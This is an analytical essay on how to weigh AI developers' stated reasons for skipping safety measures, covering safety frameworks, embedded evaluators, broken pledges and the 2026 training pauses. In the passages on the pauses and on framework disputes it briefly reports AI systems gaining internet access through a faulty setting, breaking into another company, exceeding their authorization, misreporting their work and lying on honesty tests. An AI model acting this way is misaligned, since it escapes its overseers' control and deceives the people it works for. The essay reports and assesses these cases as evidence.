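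A company's statement that it skipped a safety measure because of its rivals would lower the probability that this was the real reason only if companies with other reasons were more likely to blame rivals than companies that really feared them. This may happen when the true reason is embarrassing, but anyone who thinks so needs evidence for it. The convenience of a stated reason is grounds for giving the statement little weight, but not for treating it as evidence against the company.

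An example from Mills also applies to sceptics. A medieval monk writes that he gave food to a poor but pretty woman for the glory of God, and modern readers suspect a sexual motive. Mills thought they suspect it because sexual motives are prominent in the modern vocabulary, and nothing in the monk's conduct settles the question. In the same way, someone used to explaining companies' behaviour by greed will see greed in a developer's decisions.

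Calling every stated reason a pretext also makes the accusation untestable. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), a partisan account of warnings by developers' employees, dismisses the warnings as "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI for public messages that are too reassuring. Either criticism may be right. But if someone treats all warnings as marketing and all reassurances as a cover-up, nothing developers say could count in their favour, so nothing they say can support the accusation either.

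A pretext, in the strict sense, is a stated reason that played no part in the decision. If a stated reason is a pretext, the company's conduct shouldn't change when that reason no longer applies, and any surviving records of the discussion should be about other reasons.

### What gives a statement more weight

A company's reason for not adopting a safety measure is more credible if the company gave it before the decision, when it had nothing yet to defend. The company could still have prepared an excuse in advance, but it didn't make up the reason in response to criticism of the decision.

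A developer's statement is also more credible when it goes against the developer's interest. xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its whistleblowing function needed management's approval before it could investigate a report, and that its policy had no provision for anonymous reports. xAI had no obvious reason to invent either. A developer that says "our rivals forced us" is speaking only partly against its interest, because it admits weak resolve but also supports the case for rules that would bind those rivals.

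Outsiders can correct a developer's statement only if it is specific. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in April 2025, invites developers who believe the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to put numbers on that belief and let others criticise them. MIRI, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster, predicts that the beliefs would turn out to be poorly justified. Even if that prediction is wrong, "the risk is below 0.1% a year, for these reasons" would be more informative than "we take the risk seriously".

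A company's explanation is also more credible if the company gives it to audiences with opposite interests. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a speaker can sometimes be credible in public even when neither listener would believe a private message, because a lie that pleased one would hurt the speaker with the other. A company would fail this test if it told legislators that a month's delay would be ruinous but told investors that its lead was comfortable.

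Anthropic gives investors the same warning about AI that it gives the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, the company listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share offering. This is only modest evidence that Anthropic believes the warning, since lawyers fill prospectuses with remote dangers to protect companies from lawsuits. Anthropic also proposed a safety bill that applies only from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware finds this ironic, but a high threshold is to be expected in a law about catastrophes.

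The last check is how many of a developer's missing safety measures its stated reason explains. Fear of rivals might explain why a developer won't delay a release, but it can't explain why the developer lacks a cheap measure that its rivals already use. A developer that gives this reason for every missing measure is therefore probably wrong about some of them.

### "We would if our rivals did"

Developers give this explanation more often than any other. Under the decision rule, it means that a measure is worth more than its direct cost, but less than that cost plus the ground the company would lose to rivals. A company in that position should adopt any measure that would lose it no ground, even if it acts alone. It should also welcome a rule that binds everyone, and adopt the other measures once its rivals do.

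Developers often use the same words to make a different argument. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without safeguards, anyone the careful company turns away can use the rival's model instead, so the careful company's safeguards prevent less harm. This would be true even if the careful company lost no business. The effect lowers e, the share of the harm that the measure removes, without changing r, the ground lost to rivals.

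Anthropic used a broader form of this argument in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), which dropped the pause pledge made in earlier versions. METR describes that pledge as a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards for them are ready. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

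Anthropic had given versions of this reason since 2023, so it didn't invent it in 2026 to excuse a decision it had already made. The first version of its policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. A footnote to the October 2024 version extended the exception to cases where any frontier developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic widened the exception each time. A company might do that because it was sincere and had learned that its rivals weren't making similar pledges, or because it relaxed its promise whenever the promise was about to become hard to keep. Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities suggests that the approaching thresholds mattered too.

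The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute call such changes a "moving goalpost" and want Anthropic to restore the pledge. They say OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. They gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the nine companies they assessed, though only a C+. Anthropic's argument has some force if it really is more careful than its rivals. But every developer can believe this about itself, and none will pause if they all do.

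OpenAI's version is narrower. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first confirm that this had happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This is mainly the argument about e, and it predicts that OpenAI would weaken its safeguards only in the category where the rival's model is dangerous, only after the release, and only with a public notice.

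The conditions don't remove the worry, because a safeguard can be stronger than the worst rival's and still be poor. A company looking for an excuse to lower its standards could have pointed to xAI, which has no procedure connecting a breached danger threshold to a decision about release, according to the Future of Life Institute. Yet in November 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, according to Freedom Bunker's account of an Axios report. That counts against reading the clause as a plan to lower standards, but it is weak evidence until the company acts on it.

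Dario Amodei went further in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". As a first step, he proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed with him the same day and wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Freedom Bunker described the insiders in its headline as wanting "Everyone Leashed". A sceptic could develop this into the serious objection that common limits would suit the companies already ahead.

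| Source of the explanation | Reason given | If the reason is operative | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | A lone pause leaves the frontier to less careful developers | With a clear lead, Anthropic pauses when safeguards lag, and it supports rules that bind all | It carries on despite a clear lead, or resists a binding agreement |
| OpenAI's clause | Safeguards prevent less harm once a rival releases a similar model without them | OpenAI weakens safeguards in that category alone, after the release and publicly | It weakens them earlier, more widely or quietly |
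| Amodei's essay | Progress is too fast for safety, and developers should slow it together | Anthropic takes the steps that cost it no ground at once, and slows when others agree | It stalls on those steps, or adds conditions once others agree |

Most of these tests need a rival to do something first, and so far the developers have said little about what would satisfy them. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause in 2026. Every such call depended on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping together on identical and verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to go first, and none defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge. A company can mean every word of such an offer and never have to act on it. (Some developers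 did pause parts of their own work that year for other reasons.)

There has been some progress towards conditions that developers could meet. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. The talks began before the September debate, after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed such a body in July. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" and published figures on the progress of the company's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The figures matter more than the call because they give rivals information they could use and bring companies closer to being able to check whether the others have slowed down.

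### Have the embedded evaluators arrived?

The pledge on evaluators is easier to test, because the companies didn't make it conditional on what anyone else does. Apollo Research, a former non-profit that is now a company and tests models for deception, argues for this kind of access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that outsiders have usually tested a model just before its release, whereas some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model in-house. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use.

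Anthropic acted first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* treats the choice with some suspicion. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

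On 15 October, about five weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from people who sell security services. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security hopes that every frontier developer will do the same. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thinks the arrangement is better than nothing, but he objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and says the team will spend most of its time keeping up with the paperwork.

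On the day of the essay, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether models have attempted this in internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

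In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI gives assessors what each evaluation needs, including some of the resources its own researchers use, but this is less than employee-level access. OpenAI also presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord on outside auditors that developers signed at the White House in late September, without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report a refusal to confirm. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

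By late November 2026, evaluators had arrived at both companies, but OpenAI gave them narrower access than Altman had promised. Fear of rivals could explain why Anthropic acted without waiting for others, since the step put it at little competitive disadvantage, and why OpenAI followed within about nine weeks. But it does little to explain OpenAI's narrower terms, because Anthropic had already accepted the wider ones and OpenAI would have lost nothing by matching them. Concern for security or confidentiality fits better, as does a wish to control what outsiders find.

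Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may still achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. That influence will be the most informative of the three about a developer's motives, but no outsider can judge it until an evaluator reports something the developer would rather not act on.

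### Answers and silences in a company survey

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, developers that kept their whistleblowing policy private had to explain why. xAI's whole explanation was that the policy "Only applies to xAI employees". OpenAI's policy is also mainly for its own workforce, but OpenAI publishes it, so the reason xAI gave is unlikely to be why it kept its policy private. Whoever filled in the form may never have thought about publishing the policy and may have written down the first thing that came to mind, as one would expect from Nisbett and Wilson's work, so the answer doesn't show that xAI was hiding something.

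Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, chose "Prefer not to answer" and so skipped the entire section. It could have done so because it had no policy, had a bad one, or had legal advice against answering questionnaires.

By the summer of 2026 Z.ai was among the five companies that answered the new survey, and xAI was among the four that didn't, along with Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. A failure to respond is weak evidence that a company has something to hide, because it might reasonably expect a poor grade whatever it wrote. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, says of the companies that did respond, "It shows that they care". This is also weak evidence,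 because the Institute counts taking part in the survey towards a company's grade.

Mistral, which received the lowest grade, told Axios that the Institute's method penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so its customers can build in the safety controls they need. It added that letting a few companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself dangerous. The argument is coherent, and openness may be Mistral's real reason for leaving some safeguards to its customers. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, which is one of the Institute's main complaints. Z.ai and Meta have also released open models, yet both answered the survey, and Meta published a framework.

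### Does fear of lawsuits explain the missing containment plans?

Some explanations come from third parties. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* reports that few of the leading developers have published the containment plans that Guidelight AI Standards looked for. A lawyer commenting on Guidelight's findings suggested that developers don't publish them because they fear claims of deceptive marketing. Nobody can hold a developer to this explanation unless the developer adopts it as its own.

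Developers face a real legal risk if they make misleading statements. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business claims in the United States, has opened an investigation of the whole AI industry. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

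But every specific promise carries the same legal risk, and developers make many of them. All twelve frameworks METR counted were public before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, so companies were willing to describe safeguards in writing before the state required it. Fear of lawsuits also can't easily explain complete silence, because a company could truthfully say that it has a plan, and name the person who can order a shutdown, without promising any particular steps. Companies often don't disclose even this much. For example, the Future of Life Institute couldn't determine which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

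Secrecy is another plausible reason for a company not to publish a shutdown plan. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Either could well apply to a detailed shutdown plan. A company that withholds its plan for secrecy or for fear of lawsuits should be willing to show it to evaluators who agree to keep the details confidential, whereas a company without a plan would have nothing to show. An evaluator with employee-like access could therefore find out whether a plan exists and publish that finding without revealing the plan. To distinguish fear of lawsuits from secrecy, we would need a law that protected companies that publish a plan in good faith, since it would encourage a company worried about being sued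 to publish but not one worried about attackers.

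## What does a developer's behaviour reveal that its statements do not?

Few outsiders will ever see a developer's shutdown plan, but anyone can see when the company releases a model and which laws it supports, and sometimes how it divides its staff and computing power. Delaying a product is better evidence of a company's priorities than saying that safety comes first, because the delay costs it sales. It is still hard to work out what the company wanted from the delay.

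### What a choice reveals

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, without asking them. Paul Samuelson introduced this approach, known as revealed preference, in 1938. If a shopper buys tea when coffee is available at the same price, they apparently prefer tea. Similarly, a developer's choices show roughly how much a safety measure is worth to it. A company that pays $2 million for one monitoring system but turns down a similar one at $3 million values such a system between those prices, provided concerns about rivals or other objections didn't affect its decision.

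A developer's conduct shows what it chose but not what it believed, so a developer that doesn't care about a danger can look exactly like one that underestimates it. A choice also reveals little unless there was an alternative. Someone who buys tea in a shop with no coffee may still prefer coffee. Similarly, if nobody at a developer ever proposed a safety measure, the developer didn't reject it. Outsiders seldom know which options the leaders considered or what the developer would have had to give up for each.

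A broken promise to adopt a safety measure narrows the possible reasons for not adopting it, because somebody at the company must have known about the measure and wanted others to think the company would adopt it. Inattention is still possible, since the people who signed the promise may never have told the people who would have to keep it.

### Promises and disclosures

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on their public evidence of meeting these commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme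 for detecting insider threats, and awarded a point for each indicator if they found enough evidence in the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 52%, according to the published abstract by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but only 17% is consistent with the scores it reports for individual companies.)

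A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but not describe how, because that would help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each of the indicators for weight security, so some disclosure must be possible. They also note that the commitment doesn't suit companies that mostly don't develop models.

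Silence is stronger evidence of inaction for some measures than for others. The companies also promised to offer bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. A bounty is useless if nobody knows about it, yet the average score here was only 34%, and eight companies scored zero. Suppose half of all companies have an insider-threat programme, 30% of those publish evidence of it, and companies without one never claim to have one. A company that publishes nothing then still has a 41% chance of having a programme. If half have a bounty and 95% of those advertise it, a company that advertises nothing has only a 5% chance of having one. These percentages are invented, but they show why a zero for bounties is stronger evidence of inaction than a zero for weight security.

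A high score can mislead too. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, largely because those that don't make audio or image models passed automatically. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it a point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that the commitment on bounties was so vague that a weak scheme could satisfy it. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

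The scores don't identify a cause. A company can score zero because it fears its rivals, lacks staff, doubts the measure or follows its lawyers' advice to publish nothing. A good score also doesn't show that a promise changed what the company did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, some of those companies may have promised what they were already doing.

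### The 20% of computing power

The way a company divides its computing power shows something about its priorities, because chips given to one team can't be used for anything else at the same time. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over the next four years.

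Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, Fortune reported that it had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so if its total later quadrupled, the promised amount would be only 5% of it. OpenAI also didn't say whether it would provide the computing power evenly over the four years or mostly at the end. The reports therefore can't show that it would have missed its target, only that it was far from it after ten months.

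If Fortune's sources were right, the team asked for the chips and the leaders refused, which rules out inattention. Direct cost and fear of rivals could each explain the refusal, since the same chips could serve paying customers or train OpenAI's next model. To tell which mattered, we would need to know whether the leaders would have released the chips if rivals had set aside a fifth of theirs too. The leaders may also have doubted that the research would work. A personal quarrel is another possibility, because Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The dates of the requests would help test that explanation, since the quarrel can't account for a refusal in September, before the vote.

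### When a framework stands in the way of a release

A frontier safety framework lets outsiders compare a developer's release with a rule the developer wrote beforehand. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts contrary to its developer's intentions. If so, OpenAI may also have broken California's Senate Bill 53.

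Model Republic gives the Midas Project's account of the dispute. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do this. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler read the framework and concluded it wasn't ambiguous.

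OpenAI published the problem along with the model, which counts somewhat against deliberate concealment. But it said that it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. A cautious reading of its rule would assume that a model has a dangerous ability if the company can't tell whether it does, and OpenAI assumed the opposite. It may have believed that the risk was small, wanted to avoid a delay, or had a release team that understood the framework differently from the people who wrote it. Drafts of the framework from before the model existed would help to show which reading OpenAI had intended. If it later applied the safeguards to its next "High" model without being certain about autonomy, their cost probably wasn't what had stopped it earlier.

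Other developers have also interpreted their own rules loosely. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, saying the limit didn't apply to coding models. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. In February 2026, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said the existing evaluations still applied, and later said Google had carried out additional ones.

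In all three cases the company chose the reading that let it release the model. If the companies had merely been confused, we might expect some of them to have erred on the side of caution. But a watchdog looks for broken rules, and nobody reports that a company applied a safeguard its framework didn't require. So these three cases can't show how often developers favour the convenient reading.

### What developers ask legislators for

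A developer that skips safety measures only because it fears losing ground to rivals should welcome a law that binds them all. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US senators that the government should license the most powerful AI systems. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. There is a reasonable argument for one national rule instead of fifty different ones, but a company that wanted its rivals bound would have asked for that rule to be mandatory. This suggests that in 2025 OpenAI objected to the burden of the rules even when its rivals would share it.

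OpenAI's later positions are harder to interpret. In the last week of July 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, it endorsed a call for the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. It also joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 22 other companies in an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. A company can consistently hold both positions if it thinks only the most advanced models need slowing down. But the two are still in tension, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

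Meta had said publicly that inconsistent state rules would hold back American companies. In September 2025 it set up a political fund, the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates who favour AI development. Its spending is consistent with its statements, which makes it more likely that Meta really objects to the rules, but doesn't show whether it objects on principle or because they would cost it money. Meta has released open models, so it could easily have both reasons for signing the letter of 2026.

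A company's opposition to a bill doesn't prove that it opposes regulation, as Anthropic's case shows. Transformer relays a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that a Senate committee postponed work on its AI bills in July 2026 because Anthropic and Senator Maria Cantwell objected. They objected mainly to a provision that would have let companies report their models' risks without making the reports public. Anthropic was therefore asking for a stricter rule, as it does in public. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic already publishes such reports, so a duty to publish would burden it less than its rivals. Anthropic also supported California's Senate Bill 53, but Model Republic complains that the company then complied through a separate document much thinner than its voluntary policy.

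### The 2026 pauses as costly signals

A costly signal is an action so expensive that a company would be unlikely to take it without the motive it claims. Suppose a delay costs a company $500 million in lost business and prevents $400 million of expected harm to other people. The company also gets $300 million in benefits from the delay, such as good publicity, fewer lawsuits and less risk of theft. If it counts the harm in full, the benefits total $700 million, which exceeds the cost, so it delays. If it ignores the harm, it counts only $300 million in benefits and doesn't delay. A delay therefore shows that the company gives the harm some weight. But if the company's own benefits were $600 million, it would delay even if it ignored the harm, so the delay would reveal nothing about its concern for others.

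OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is closer to this last case. The company stopped training its strongest models because a research model had exploited a faulty setting to get some access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

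A company that cared only about itself would probably have paused too. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two months earlier, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and more bad publicity. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If the block on internet access slows research, it is better evidence than the pause, because the slowdown is ongoing. But the block also protects OpenAI from further incidents.

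In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian account of a Reuters story, also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets an extremely high standard of safety and alignment for the models it releases.

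The cancellation cost OpenAI some sales and came shortly before its developer conference. But OpenAI had released the original GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a strong product to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Concern for customers is also enough to explain the decision, since businesses don't want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. OpenAI was also raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and a scandal over a new model could have put that at risk.

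Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way because it didn't follow an incident. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it.

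The real loss is probably smaller. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports from Amodei's notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which makes up for part of the lost time. The company also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. But it moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Those transfers may set the company back more than the delay itself, because people who change teams don't usually change back after six weeks.

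Part of this spending would make sense even for a company that cared only about itself. Anthropic's weights are among its most valuable property, so it would want to prevent their theft even if a stolen model could never hurt anyone. The alignment work is better evidence of concern for others, although it also makes the product more reliable.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, raises the possibility that publicity was the motive. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose about 7% on the day of Amodei's announcement. The author concedes that the rise is hard to interpret, because index funds had to buy the shares that day. A more serious complaint is that only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start and when it will actually start. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining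 other models and would have been busy with later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up little by delaying, and the delay reveals almost nothing about its motives.

There is some evidence against both suspicions. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October disclosed a delay of more than a month and listed it as a risk, because safety work could slow the company relative to competitors. Anthropic therefore didn't invent the delay for the November announcement. It also told investors that the delay might hurt them when it wanted them to buy shares, and a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. Anthropic's embedded evaluators might confirm when pretraining starts, if their access extends that far.

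Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. His best example may be Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. Amodei said in October that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. But fear of liability could also explain the delay. Transformer expects companies to hold back dangerous models because they don't want the blame for a catastrophe, and gives Mythos as an example. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

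The next table gives rough guesses at how likely each act is for a company that cares about harm to others and for one that cares only about its own losses.

| Act | Cares about others | Cares only about itself | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training for 11 days after an incident | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic delays pretraining for six weeks without an incident | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 |

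On these guesses, someone who initially thought the two motives equally likely would be 55% confident that OpenAI was motivated by concern for others after seeing its pause, and 75% confident that Anthropic was after seeing its delay. But if Anthropic wouldn't have started before January anyway, the delay's likelihood ratio falls to about 1, and the 75% returns to 50%.

Anthropic's waiting period is better evidence of fear of rivals than of concern for others. The company says that after training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. A company held back by its rivals would behave this way, accepting a short wait alone and a longer one if everyone had to wait. If Anthropic objected mainly to the delay itself,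 it would have little reason to propose a longer one, though it might still do so if it expected a common limit to protect its lead. The voluntary wait is also easy to get around, because work on alignment and security is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts.

OpenAI has now resumed training and replaced the cancelled model, so the sacrifices those two decisions required are mostly in the past. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Amodei on 30 November by proposing shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI should become, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A developer gives up much less by making a proposal than by delaying training. Anthropic may still extend its delay, because Amodei has said that the company will wait beyond January if its security isn't good enough. An extension would be stronger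 evidence than the original six-week delay, particularly if a rival had just released a better model.

### Which measures a developer adopts and which it skips

Any single act has several possible explanations, so it helps to look at many of a developer's choices together. For example, an outsider could list 12 measures available to the developer and sort them by price and by whether they delay releases.

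| | Delays releases | Doesn't delay releases |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Adopts 0 of 3 | Adopts 2 of 3 |
| Cheap | Adopts 1 of 3 | Adopts 3 of 3 |

The developer's choices depend more on whether a measure delays releases than on its price. It adopts five of the six measures that cause no delay and only one of the six that do, whereas it adopts four of the six cheap measures and two of the six expensive ones. A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to be its main reason for rejecting measures. But we can't tell from this pattern whether it avoids delays because it fears its rivals or would avoid them anyway. To find out, we would have to see whether it accepts more delays when no competitor is close.

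Wang and colleagues' results show this kind of pattern across 16 companies. All of them described what their models can do, which also helps to sell them. Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse, had real resources or authority, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the US government. The companies were more willing to publish information that attracts customers than to show that they had given anyone the power or knowledge to interfere with their plans. A company that puts sales first might well do this, but so might one that simply doesn't publish how it runs itself.

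Critics tend to list the safety measures a developer lacks, while the developer lists those it has, and either list can create a pattern through its omissions. A safer approach is to use a list that someone drew up before looking at the company, as Wang and colleagues did with the White House commitments.

A developer's behaviour can also change. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on a generous reading of its own framework. Its agents later broke into Hugging Face, and in September it cancelled a model that fell short of its standards. The break-in may have convinced OpenAI's leaders that the danger was greater than they had thought, or it may have made another incident too damaging for the company. We will learn more if OpenAI stays as strict after the publicity has died down, or applies the same standard to dangers that haven't yet caused an accident.

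## How reliable are whistleblowers, leaks and court records?

Outsiders could see that OpenAI cancelled a model, but they weren't in the meeting where its leaders made that decision. Insiders may have been there or read the emails afterwards. Their evidence can distinguish between causes that look the same from outside, such as direct cost and fear of rivals, because people arguing about a safety measure usually mention what worries them. But outsiders see this evidence only when somebody decides to release it, and that person often wants to prove a point.

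### Four kinds of insider evidence

Messages written while a decision was still open are the best evidence of the reasons for it. The writers didn't yet know how the decision would turn out, and most didn't expect strangers to read their words. A message can show that somebody knew about a safety measure on a certain date and what objection they raised. The OpenAI emails that The New York Times reported in September 2026 are an example.

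Sworn testimony usually comes years after the events, when memories have faded. But witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and the other side's lawyers can cross-examine them. Former colleagues can contradict people who publish their recollections under their own names, but that is a weaker check. Readers can't find out what job an anonymous source held or what grudges they have, though a careful journalist may have done so.

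| Evidence | What it can establish | Who selects it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the time of the decision | Who knew what, and which objections people raised | A leaker, or the lawyers on one side | Replies, conversations, and anything people avoided writing down |
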